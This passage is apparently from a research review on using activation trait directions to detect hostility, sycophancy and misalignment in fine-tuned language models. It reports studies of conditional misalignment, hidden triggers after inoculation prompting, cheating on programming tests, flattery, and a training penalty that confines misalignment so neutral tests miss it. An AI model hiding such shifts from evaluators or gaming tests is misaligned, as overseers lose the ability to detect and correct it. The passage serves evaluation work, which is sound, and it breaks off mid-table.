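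The retailer's engineers could put the rude staff transcripts in the prompt of last week's checkpoint as examples, instead of training on them. Any resulting hostility would be context-induced. Liu and colleagues tested harmful answers presented as demonstrations, and their results suggest that this can cause broad misbehaviour in some models and little in others.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe to separate ethical from unethical answers to yes/no questions, then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and should answer everything with the opposite of the truth. After that instruction and only two example answers, the probe classified unethical answers as ethical. The examples were false statements about the Fortune 500 and the size of the Earth, and did not mention ethics.

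This resembles emergent misalignment, but the instruction covered every question, so Gemma may only have been tracking which answer the game called for. To test the examples alone, the engineers would leave out any instruction and ask about unrelated subjects, such as table sizes. They would compare the rude transcripts with polite ones of the same length, and with the same rude ones presented as complaints for review. If hostility rises only when the rude replies appear as the model's own earlier replies, the model is continuing a pattern and isn't just reacting to rude words.

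### Topic, tone and the model's own stance

A trait reading might change with the subject of a conversation or the user's tone while the model's own stance stays the same. If the Assistant Axis simply tracked the topic of conversation, we would expect the high $R^2$ for user messages.

Some directions respond to text that the model only reads. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, projected two small Qwen models' activations onto eight emotion directions as the models processed tweets. A classifier using only those projections distinguished positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy. This is unsurprising because the directions came from labelled emotional text. Directions built from a model's own replies may respond less to what the model reads.

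A reading taken just before the reply can still reflect both the user's feelings and the tone of the coming answer. Sofroniew and colleagues read Claude's activations at that point after users described emotional situations. A complaint about a colleague who stole credit activated the "angry" direction, presumably because the user was angry. But the "loving" direction was active in every scenario they list, which fits the sympathetic reply Claude would probably give.

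The engineers can separate these explanations by running finished conversations through a single checkpoint and averaging the trait readings over the tokens of the last reply. The table shows the readings that each explanation predicts.

| Conversation | Follows the model's stance | Follows the topic of refunds | Follows hostile words anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm refund dispute, civil reply | Low | High | Low |
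| Abusive customer in a refund dispute, same civil reply | Low | High | High |
| Calm refund dispute, civil reply quoting an abusive e-mail | Low | High | High |
| Calm question about table sizes, hostile reply | High | Low | High |

Sofroniew and colleagues controlled for wording more tightly. They changed only the number in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the emotion readings changed with it. This rules out a response to particular words, though the readings could still reflect danger to the user rather than anything about the assistant.

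They also found the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text and removed those components from their emotion directions. The retailer could do the same with calm refund disputes to make its hostility direction less sensitive to refunds. But the procedure can discard useful information, and Khan and colleagues found that it didn't consistently help their directions predict sentiment.

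The best evidence that readings can follow a role comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who replayed a debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious. The factuality readings switched back and forth with the side the model was playing, although the topic stayed the same. A science-fiction story about a conscious AI with the model's own name changed the readings much less than a conversation in which the model played such a part. Factuality isn't a character trait, so the retailer would still need to check its hostility direction.

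A direction specific to one speaker might help. According to the essay *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, Sofroniew and colleagues found distinct representations for the current speaker and the other speaker. Without such a direction, the engineers can still estimate how much the customer's words add to the hostility reading by measuring the same civil reply after a calm message and after an abusive one. If the readings are 1.2 and 1.9, a reading of 1.9 in the refund conversation could come entirely from the customer's swearing.

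## Weight changes that show only in some contexts

Training on the staff transcripts could make the new checkpoint turn hostile in the refund conversation without changing its readings under a neutral prompt. If the staff were rude mainly to angry customers who wanted refunds, a model that becomes rude only to such customers will predict the transcripts better than one that becomes rude to everyone.

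Suppose the fine-tune raises the hostility reading by 1.3 in angry refund disputes and nowhere else. If 2% of the test prompts are disputes, the average rise is 0.026, far below the standard deviation of 0.5. If none are disputes, the average rise is zero, no matter how many routine questions the test includes.

### Insecure code and a coding prompt

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced shifts like this in GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1. They fine-tuned three copies of each model on each of several mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat replies. They then asked each copy eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each with no system prompt and 100 times each with a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The system prompt contains no request for bad behaviour, but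 it resembles the coding tasks in the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in training data | GPT‑4o, no system prompt | GPT‑4o, coding prompt | GPT‑4.1, no system prompt | GPT‑4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

GPT‑4o trained only on insecure code had given misaligned answers to standard questions about 20% of the time. Replacing a tenth of the code with ordinary chat nearly eliminated misaligned answers to those questions, but a quarter of the model's answers under the coding prompt were still misaligned. The original GPT‑4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the misalignment reflects a conditional weight-level shift rather than the effect of the prompt alone.

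Other reminders of code also increased misalignment. It rose when the researchers put the question inside a web application template, and rose more moderately when they added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. When they trained that model on a mixture containing bad security advice instead of insecure code, adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to a question was enough to bring out the misalignment, and few testers would think to include that sentence in a safety test.

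The averages also hide differences between questions. For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew. This pattern held when the researchers trained six copies at three of the shares.

### Poisonous fish recipes

In the insecure-code experiment, the good and bad data looked quite different, but the retailer's transcripts all look alike. The rude ones may differ from the polite ones only in what the customer wanted. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar case with recipes. Every fish recipe in their training data contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe.

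They then asked the eight questions in two versions, one ordinary and one mentioning fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT‑4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 0% for the ordinary versions of both questions. The model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so that benchmark would not have revealed the misalignment either.

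The shift was less well hidden in GPT‑4.1. The main text of *Conditional misalignment* reports zero misalignment on the ordinary questions for every mixture, but its appendix shows GPT‑4.1 giving misaligned answers to several of these questions when poisonous recipes made up only 10% of the mixture. A neutral-prompt test could have caught part of that shift.

### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

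A developer who finds emergent misalignment might try to remove it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT‑4o models trained only on insecure code, using up to 10,000 helpful chat replies. Afterwards, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the standard rate. But that is only about ten of 2,400 answers, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. The further training had removed nearly all of the misalignment in both contexts, so this result is much weaker evidence of a hidden shift than the mixing experiments provide.

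Inoculation prompting left stronger triggers. In this method, developers train the model with a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. They then use the model without the prompt, hoping the behaviour will not appear. Anthropic has used the method in training its Claude models.

In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without an inoculation prompt answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers trained ten more models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt, and excluded one of them. The other nine almost never answered "Hitler" with no system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt.

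Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back as much as 90% of the time in some copies of the model and never in others. That prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation only partly explains its effect. With a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, only close paraphrases of the prompt brought Hitler back. It is hard to predict how many different prompts will trigger a persona.

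The source of the training replies also matters. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT‑4.1 while training it on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its replies to the standard questions were misaligned when Qwen3-32B had written the trivia answers, and 11.6% when GPT‑4.1 had. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. The retailer's transcripts came from people, whose style presumably differs more from the model's than another model's would.

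These results all come from scoring replies, and outside users of GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 cannot read the models' activations. The results therefore don't show whether a trait reading under a neutral prompt would have stayed normal along with the answers. It might have risen, as Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent did before misaligned answers appeared. But if the activations change only when the prompt contains Python, their projections under a neutral prompt will be the same in both checkpoints, and the reading will miss the change.

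### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Some trained behaviours stay in the context where the model learned them, and others spread. To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which a chat model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context and local personas that particular prompts bring out. In this model, if a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the default and the behaviour spreads. If the persona is very different from the default, training mostly changes that local persona, so the behaviour mostly stays in its original context.

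To test it, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and cheating on programming tests. They trained a separate copy for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. Let $B(s'; s)$ be how strongly a model trained under prompt $s$ shows the behaviour under prompt $s'$. The narrowness of the training is

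$$\Delta(s) = B(s;s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s';s)$$

where $S$ contains the other test prompts, apart from any that ask for the behaviour. For example, goblin training under three of the system prompts produced goblins in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under the others, on average, for a narrowness of about 63 points. A narrowness near zero means that the behaviour spread everywhere or that the model never learned it, so the two rates need reporting as well.

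The researchers also measured how far each system prompt moved the original model from its default persona. They appended 10,000 pieces of web text to each prompt, averaged the activations at the last input token, and did the same with no system prompt. The distance between two averages is one minus their cosine similarity, averaged over a band of middle layers. These averages are not trait directions, because they don't contrast the presence of a trait with its absence.

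The further a training prompt was from the default persona, the less the trained behaviour spread to other contexts. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's abstract refers to similarity to the default persona, but the experiment measured distance from it. Each figure is an average over four behaviours with 15 training prompts each, and the correlation varied between behaviours. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend using distance to rank contexts, not to predict how far a behaviour will spread.

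This result means that a neutral prompt is most likely to miss the shifts learned furthest from the default persona. A staff member losing patience with an abusive customer is probably further from that persona than one giving the width of a table. But Zhao and colleagues varied only the system prompt, so their results don't show whether the same relationship holds when a conversation sets the context, as it does in most of the retailer's transcripts.

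Earlier training can also change how far a new behaviour spreads. When the researchers trained a model on goblins only under a character prompt, goblins appeared in 0.4% of replies in other contexts. When they first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt, the figure was 46.4% after that round and 68.0% after the character-prompt round. The earlier training can also be on a different behaviour, as goblin training reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 points to 7.4. The same staff transcripts might therefore produce a shift confined to one context in one checkpoint and a general shift in another.

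A developer can also make a shift narrower on purpose. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice under the meaningless system prompt "The session number is 849172", and penalized any change in its predictions when it had no system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time under the session-number prompt and 48.8% under others. With the penalty, the rate rose to 68.8% under the session-number prompt and fell to 3.3% under others, so a test that left that prompt out would miss most of the misalignment.

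A similar penalty has also been used for a good purpose, to reduce cheating in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where nobody was directly teaching the model to cheat. Cheating fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt in the main comparison. The penalty applies to the model's predictions and not directly to its activations, so a trait reading could still change under the neutral prompt.

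### Locating a behaviour by token position

A chat prompt begins with the system prompt and ends with the assistant header, a few template tokens that open the assistant's turn and are the same whatever the system prompt contains. Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find which of these positions a learned behaviour depended on. They ran the fine-tuned model on a prompt and, at one layer, replaced its activations at the chosen positions with those the original model computed for the same tokens, then let the fine-tuned model write its reply. If the behaviour became less common, the fine-tuned activations at those positions had been contributing to it.

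In models where the effects of goblin training stayed narrow, patching the tokens before the user's question, which include the system prompt, removed much of the behaviour, while patching the header had little effect. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", in which the goblin behaviour spread widely, showed the opposite pattern. For cheating on programming tests, patching the header had the larger effect in most models, but the earlier tokens mattered more in models where the cheating was narrower. In one broadly affected model, patching the header at a single layer lowered cheating from 72% to 46%.

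This suggests why a neutral prompt can miss a narrow shift. The behaviour depends on a change in how the model processes particular words in the system prompt, and a neutral prompt doesn't contain those words. A broad shift depends more on the header. Every chat prompt has a header, and it usually includes the last prompt token, where the engineers take their reading. The two routes partly overlap, because attention lets the header tokens use information from the system prompt. The experiment also changed one layer at a time in a small model, so it may have missed behaviour that depends on several layers together.

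The retailer's engineers could try the same thing on the refund conversation. They would replace the new checkpoint's activations with last week's at the manager's instructions, then at the customer's messages, then at the header, and score the replies each time. If the score dropped sharply when they patched the customer's messages, that would suggest the fine-tune had changed how the model processes complaints.

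### The spread of the goblins

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins could easily have been mistaken for a context-induced shift, because most of them appeared under the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt called for a "playful use of language". OpenAI traced them to training by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

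OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt. It attributes the wider spread to transfer during training, which later training then reinforced. Some of the model's outputs became fine-tuning examples, so an answer that mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt could train the model to mention them under other prompts. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as other creatures, in the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5.

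OpenAI removed the context in March 2026 by retiring the Nerdy personality, and creature words became less common in GPT‑5.4's replies. They became more common again with GPT‑5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

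Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on direct examples of the goblin habit, under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt. The habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI, by contrast, rewarded a style in a large model that had already had much other training. Zhao and colleagues' two-round experiments suggest that such earlier training could help a habit spread.

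### Good behaviour in the wrong context

The training data need not contain any bad behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on answers that were appropriate in their original context. Some answers advised researchers to preserve their data so that others could check their work. The team then asked the models about cases where the same advice would be harmful, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' private data.

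Misaligned answers on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In another experiment, the models learned to select farm animals by sex, and misaligned answers about the treatment of men and women rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2.0% of the time. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

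The retailer's transcripts could easily cause this kind of confusion. If they show staff firmly and rightly refusing refunds to hotels that returned worn-out beds, the new checkpoint might refuse just as firmly when a parent reports that a cot has collapsed. Rewriting the rude transcripts politely wouldn't prevent this, because the hotel refusals were appropriate. Adding general safety examples might not help either. In the privacy experiment, even 4,000 of them did not reliably reduce the misalignment, while 50 good answers to questions about private data brought it down to the original rate.

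A direction for general misalignment would probably miss these shifts too. Bakman and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of their three subjects and found them nearly at right angles to one another. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had found cosines above 0.8 between directions from different training sets.

The researchers think the behaviour transfers because the model represents the two kinds of question similarly before training, so the same change in weights affects both similarly. If a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix and training changes that matrix by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $\Delta W h$, which is similar for similar activations. When the researchers made the model represent the training and test questions less similarly during fine-tuning, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models also learned the training answers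 somewhat less well, which may account for part of the fall.

### Predicting where a shift will appear

If similar prompts shift together, engineers may be able to predict where a new behaviour will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning moved the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They found the 128 main directions of movement on the training prompts and tried to rebuild each test prompt's movement from them. At the last prompt token, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual movement averaged about 0.7 to 0.9.

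Some test prompts moved more like the training prompts than others did, and similarity before fine-tuning helped to predict which. Let $a_i$ be the original model's activation for test prompt $i$, $\mu$ the average for the training prompts, and $P$ the projection onto the main directions in which the training prompts differ. The overlap is

$$p_i = \frac{\lVert P(a_i - \mu) \rVert}{\lVert a_i - \mu \rVert}$$

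At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the movement could be rebuilt, compared with 3% for the same number of random directions. In the final layer it explained only 26%. The results come from three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all within one model family. They also cover movement of any kind, and a prompt can move in the same direction as the training prompts without producing a harmful reply.

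Such a measure would be useful because the triggers in *Conditional misalignment* included instructions that a tester would be unlikely to try. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested one and found that prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when the model's activations just before the reply were closer to those under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

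### Choosing the test prompts

The retailer's engineers still need neutral prompts, because some weight-level shifts appear in every context. They also need prompts that resemble the training data. The easiest source is staff transcripts that they left out of the fine-tune, each cut off just before the staff member's reply. For a matched control, they can change one feature of a prompt and keep the rest the same, as in the paired fishing-trip questions.

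Suppose the transcripts have an old-fashioned layout, with a ticket number at the top and "Agent:" before each reply. The engineers run four prompts through both checkpoints and get these invented hostility readings:

| Prompt | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about table sizes, normal layout | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Refund complaint, transcript layout | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
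| Same refund complaint, normal layout | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Same question about table sizes, transcript layout | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The neutral prompt in the first row shows no rise. If the engineers saw only the second row, they would probably attribute the rise to the complaint, but the controls in the last two rows show that the layout accounts for most of it. They can run the same prompts through the control fine-tune, which they trained on politely rewritten transcripts, to check that the rise reflects rudeness and not just familiarity with the layout. They should also score the replies from every checkpoint.

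The layout is only one feature that might matter, so the engineers should also try the manager's instructions, swearing, and safety complaints such as the collapsed cot. To find less obvious cases, they can use last week's checkpoint to calculate how much each of several thousand logged conversations overlaps with the training prompts, then test those with the highest overlap. They should also test some with low overlap, in case the ranking is wrong.

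The engineers need to report each context separately. If the new checkpoint is hostile in 20% of replies in one context and never in 19 others, the overall rate is 1%, which might look like noise. But with 40 contexts and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about two will look suspicious by luck. They can retest any suspicious contexts with fresh questions.

A company that buys a fine-tuned model may not know what the training data looked like, so it can't write prompts that resemble it. It can still test the model in the contexts where it plans to use it, and it can ask the supplier for a sample of the training prompts. The sample doesn't need to include the replies, which the supplier may be less willing to share.

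## Whether a trait direction measures the trait it is named after

All of these comparisons depend on the hostility direction tracking hostility. The engineers named it after the instructions they used to extract it, but those instructions may also have changed other things, such as how often the model refused requests, and the direction could be tracking any of these changes.

### Separating, predicting and causing

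The claim that a trait direction "works" may mean that it separates the examples used to build it, that it predicts the trait in new material, or that adding it to a model's activations produces the trait. Each can be true without the others.

If the retailer's model uses a lot of exclamation marks when told to be hostile, a direction that tracks exclamation marks will separate the hostile answers in the extraction set from the polite ones. But it will miss the remark about the refund policy being in plain English, because that remark has no exclamation marks. Adding the direction to the model's activations will probably make the model sound excited.

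A direction that tracks the customer's anger can't separate the extraction answers, because the hostile and polite ones respond to the same questions. But if the new checkpoint is rude mainly to angry customers, the direction will predict rudeness in real conversations quite well, even though adding it might make the model apologise. A direction for "clerk at the end of a double shift" might make the model snap at people when added, even if the model's usual rudeness has nothing to do with tiredness and gives a normal reading along that direction.

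Separating the extraction examples is the easiest of the three, because a difference of means can separate groups that mean nothing. Suppose the engineers ignore what 400 answers say and label half of them hostile at random. If activations have $d$ independent dimensions with equal spread, and each group has $n$ answers, the two averages still differ a little in every dimension by chance. Along the line joining them, the groups are about

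$$\sqrt{2d/n}$$

standard deviations apart. With $d = 4{,}000$ and $n = 200$, that is 6.3, an almost perfect separation that would vanish on new answers. Real activations have correlated dimensions, so the effect is smaller, but the engineers should still test the direction on answers they didn't use to build it. They can also shuffle the labels, extract a direction again and see how well it does.

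Adding a direction to a model can change a trait that the direction does not measure. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took directions for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate from Lu and colleagues' role library and added them to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B while the models answered philosophy questions from users who had already given an opinion. For comparison, they used a sycophancy direction built from about 2,000 labelled examples, which reduced the models' preference for the user's answer. The role directions produced, on average, 68% of that reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Yet they were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy direction, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value.

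This matters for monitoring. If $\hat{s}$ is the sycophancy direction and $\hat{r}$ a role direction, both of length 1, then adding $\alpha\hat{r}$ to an activation $h$ gives a sycophancy reading at that layer of

$$\hat{s}^{\top}(h + \alpha\hat{r}) = \hat{s}^{\top}h + \alpha\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. In Gemma, $\alpha$ was positive and the cosines for the three roles were zero or above. On the same text, then, the sycophancy reading at that layer would have stayed put or risen while the model became less sycophantic. A reading at a later layer might have caught the improvement.

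The Qwen result is weaker than it looks from the 98% figure. Random directions of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, and the three roles exceeded the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. A direction's name also didn't reliably predict its effect. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by adding the directions for "scientist" and "contrarian", but in Qwen they had to subtract them.

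### Other causes of a high reading

The engineers can test rival explanations by writing replies in which hostility and the rival feature come apart.

| What the direction may track | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Style | Put courteous replies into clipped, informal sentences and insults into long, formal ones |
| Length | Compare long insults with short courtesies |
| Topic | Compare equally polite replies about refunds and table sizes |
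| Role-play | Compare insults in a requested scene about a rude waiter with insults aimed at the customer |
| Refusal | Compare courteous refusals with rude approvals |
| Mention of the trait | Have the model politely explain the company's policy on hostile customers |

For the refusal test, one reply might be "I'm afraid we can't refund a bed after 90 days" and the other "Fine, have your money and stop whining." If the polite refusal has the higher reading, the direction is probably tracking refusal. The role-play test is harder to interpret, because writing a convincing rude waiter may well use some of the same internal computation as being rude. Equal readings would mean that the retailer can't use the direction to tell role-play from actual rudeness.

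If a direction fails one of these controls, the engineers can add the cases that caused the failure to both sides of the extraction set and recompute the direction. They then need fresh replies for the next test.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a good trait for testing these methods because researchers can define part of it without judging tone. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used questions with known answers, such as 18 − 12. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct one. Sycophantic agreement means $y = c$ but $c \neq y^*$, and genuine agreement means $y = c = y^*$. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, to exclude cases where it agreed with a wrong claim because it didn't know the answer.

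They studied praise separately by adding compliments to the answers. To keep the direction from tracking individual words, they varied the compliments and included both "terribly effective", which should count as flattery, and lukewarm phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which shouldn't.

They scored each direction by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random example with the trait gets a higher reading than a random example without it:

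$$\text{AUROC} = P(r^{+} > r^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r^{+} = r^{-})$$

A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A score well below 0.5 means the direction ranks examples backwards, which can happen when someone applies it to a new dataset.

In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the AUROC for distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement was about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from about 0.99 in the earliest layers to 0.07 by layer 25, then partly rose again. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both in all layers. An early-layer "sycophancy" direction would therefore mostly detect agreement, including agreement with a customer who is right. That may be why the sycophancy direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* also detected agreement about facts.

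A direction for falsehood could also explain the high scores in the middle layers. It would separate sycophantic from genuine agreement just as well, because sycophantic agreement is false by definition and genuine agreement is true. The steering results count against this explanation. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic-agreement direction, the model accepted more false claims but continued to accept true ones at nearly the same rate. A falsehood direction should have made it reject the true claims. The researchers could test this further with wrong answers that disagree with the user.

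Adding the praise direction likewise changed praise much more than either kind of agreement, and the pattern held in two smaller models. So an engineer could suppress one form of sycophancy while barely changing the other.

People seem to perceive something that these forms share. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) derived a questionnaire from human ratings of chatbots and found three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share an overall construct, although people saw obsequiousness as a fault and tended to like excitement. A single score may therefore be reasonable for describing how sycophantic a chatbot seems, even if separate mechanisms inside the model produce the different forms.

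### Two clusters of sycophancy data

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested how well readings carry over to new material, using five datasets on deception and five on sycophancy. The tests were mainly on Llama 3.2-3B, with Llama 3-8B as a secondary check.

For sycophancy, the researchers had the model play five agreeable characters, including a yes-man, a flatterer and an enabler, and five disagreeable ones, including a critic and a blunt adviser. Each character answered 12 questions under two versions of its instructions. Following Lu and colleagues' method for the Assistant Axis, the researchers computed one vector per character, here at layer 14, and ran a principal component analysis on the vectors. The first component cleanly separated the agreeable characters from the disagreeable ones, and the default assistant fell near the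 disagreeable ones. They built a deception axis the same way from eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones.

So far this shows only that the axes separate the characters they came from. The researchers next used the axes zero-shot, projecting replies from the ten datasets onto each axis without training on any of those datasets. Both the first component and the plain difference between the two groups of characters ranked the replies usefully, though better on some datasets than others.

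They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. One kind of probe took the full activation as input, and the other took only the activation's positions along the first three persona components. The three-number probes did better on most pairs of different datasets but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. This makes sense if the full activation lets a probe learn quirks of its training data that help only on that data. Any probe with only three inputs has less room to learn quirks, so Mahadik and Skapars also compared the persona components with random directions and with the main directions of each dataset. They conclude that the persona components give probes a useful starting point.

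The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes trained on full activations transferred well between datasets in the same cluster and poorly between clusters. Switching to persona components improved transfer most between clusters. The deception datasets did not divide as clearly.

The researchers leave open whether the clusters are different states of the model or a by-product of how they built the axis. The axis seems unlikely to explain the clusters fully, because the split also appears in probes that don't use it. But the datasets could be the cause. Three of the five come from one benchmark, ELEPHANT, and cover emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) classes these as implicit affirmation rather than explicit praise, so the clusters might reflect that difference. They might also reflect the format that the three datasets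 share.

The samples were also small, with 22 to 40 test replies in each sycophancy dataset. If half of 22 replies are sycophantic, an AUROC of 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.19, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one pair's score.

A study of factual questions could easily miss a similar gap. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found that probes for detecting when a model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one transferred well between sets of factual questions. This is good evidence that the probes detect capitulation on facts, but weak evidence that they would detect flattery.

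A single "sycophancy" reading can therefore miss changes, including opposite changes that cancel out. Suppose an update makes the retailer's model less willing to accept false claims about delivery dates but more flattering about customers' taste in sofas. If the agreement reading falls by half a standard deviation and the praise reading rises by the same amount, their average doesn't move. The engineers should report the two separately. Hostility may also have parts, such as contempt, impatience and threats. The engineers can check by extracting a direction from examples of each part and testing it on examples of the others.

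Mahadik and Skapars found that an axis built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together helped probes transfer across both behaviours. This is useful for a general alarm, but it makes the trait's name less meaningful. If the same axis responds to both deception and sycophancy, it may track a broader departure from the default assistant, which is also the drawback of the Assistant Axis.

### Traits already at full strength, and traits the model refuses to show

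An audit by Zeng and colleagues shows that the extraction procedure does not work for every trait. They scored each of their 53 traits from 0 to 100 before and after steering. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 before steering and gained no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. The remaining traits, including those for which the procedure produced no usable examples, were "intractable".

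In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 29 were natural, 18 were steerable and five were intractable, not counting "evil", which the model had refused to act out. The natural traits included empathy, trustworthiness and patience. The traits that responded most to steering were largely ones that training discourages, such as hyperbole and hallucination.

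Traits that already score near the top of the scale have the same ceiling problem as Qwen3-4B's acceptance rates. In Kelkar and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 32B sided with the user 84% of the time before steering. A rise to 96% would add only 12 points, but in log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, it would equal a rise from 50% to 82%. Log-odds therefore make such a change easier to see, as long as the rate hasn't reached 100%.

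Saturation also affects the direction itself. If a model is patient by default, telling it to be patient changes very little, so the difference between its "patient" and "impatient" answers mostly reflects how it changes when it follows an instruction to be impatient. Adding that direction may not make the model more patient. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27.4 points on average.

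Refusal can hide a shift in a different way. After Zeng and colleagues transferred an "evil" direction into gpt-oss-20b from a fine-tuned variant, the average evil score peaked at 61.6, but the answers varied widely (standard deviation 44.4). In some of the harmless answers, the model began reasoning towards harmful content in its written working, then flagged this as harmful and refused. An average over the whole output would mix the harmful reasoning with the refusal.

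The retailer's new checkpoint might similarly have become more inclined to insult people and also quicker to end heated conversations. More of its replies would be courteous refusals, which could lower the average hostility reading. The engineers should count refusals separately and compare readings on the remaining replies. Those replies may come from easier conversations, so the engineers should also run both checkpoints over the same finished replies.

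The audit's labels describe how the models' answers responded to one procedure. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their directions with random or shuffled-label ones, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Their judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models tested. Its results were similar to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, but that check used answers from a third model, so it couldn't show whether gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers too highly.

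### Repeatability and accuracy

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* makes a different case for trait directions, which is that they give steadier scores than questionnaires. It tests the "Big Five" traits from personality psychology. A judge scores the model's answers under the positive and negative prompts, which gives two averages, $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. If $k$ is the neutral prompt's position between those two reference points, from 0 to 1, the final score is

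$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{neg}} + k\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}).$$

The researchers repeated this with ten sets of differently worded prompts. They did the same for two questionnaires on which the model rated itself, and for open-ended answers that a judge scored directly. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the ten sets for two of the traits.

| | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Activation-based score |
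|---|---|---|---|---|
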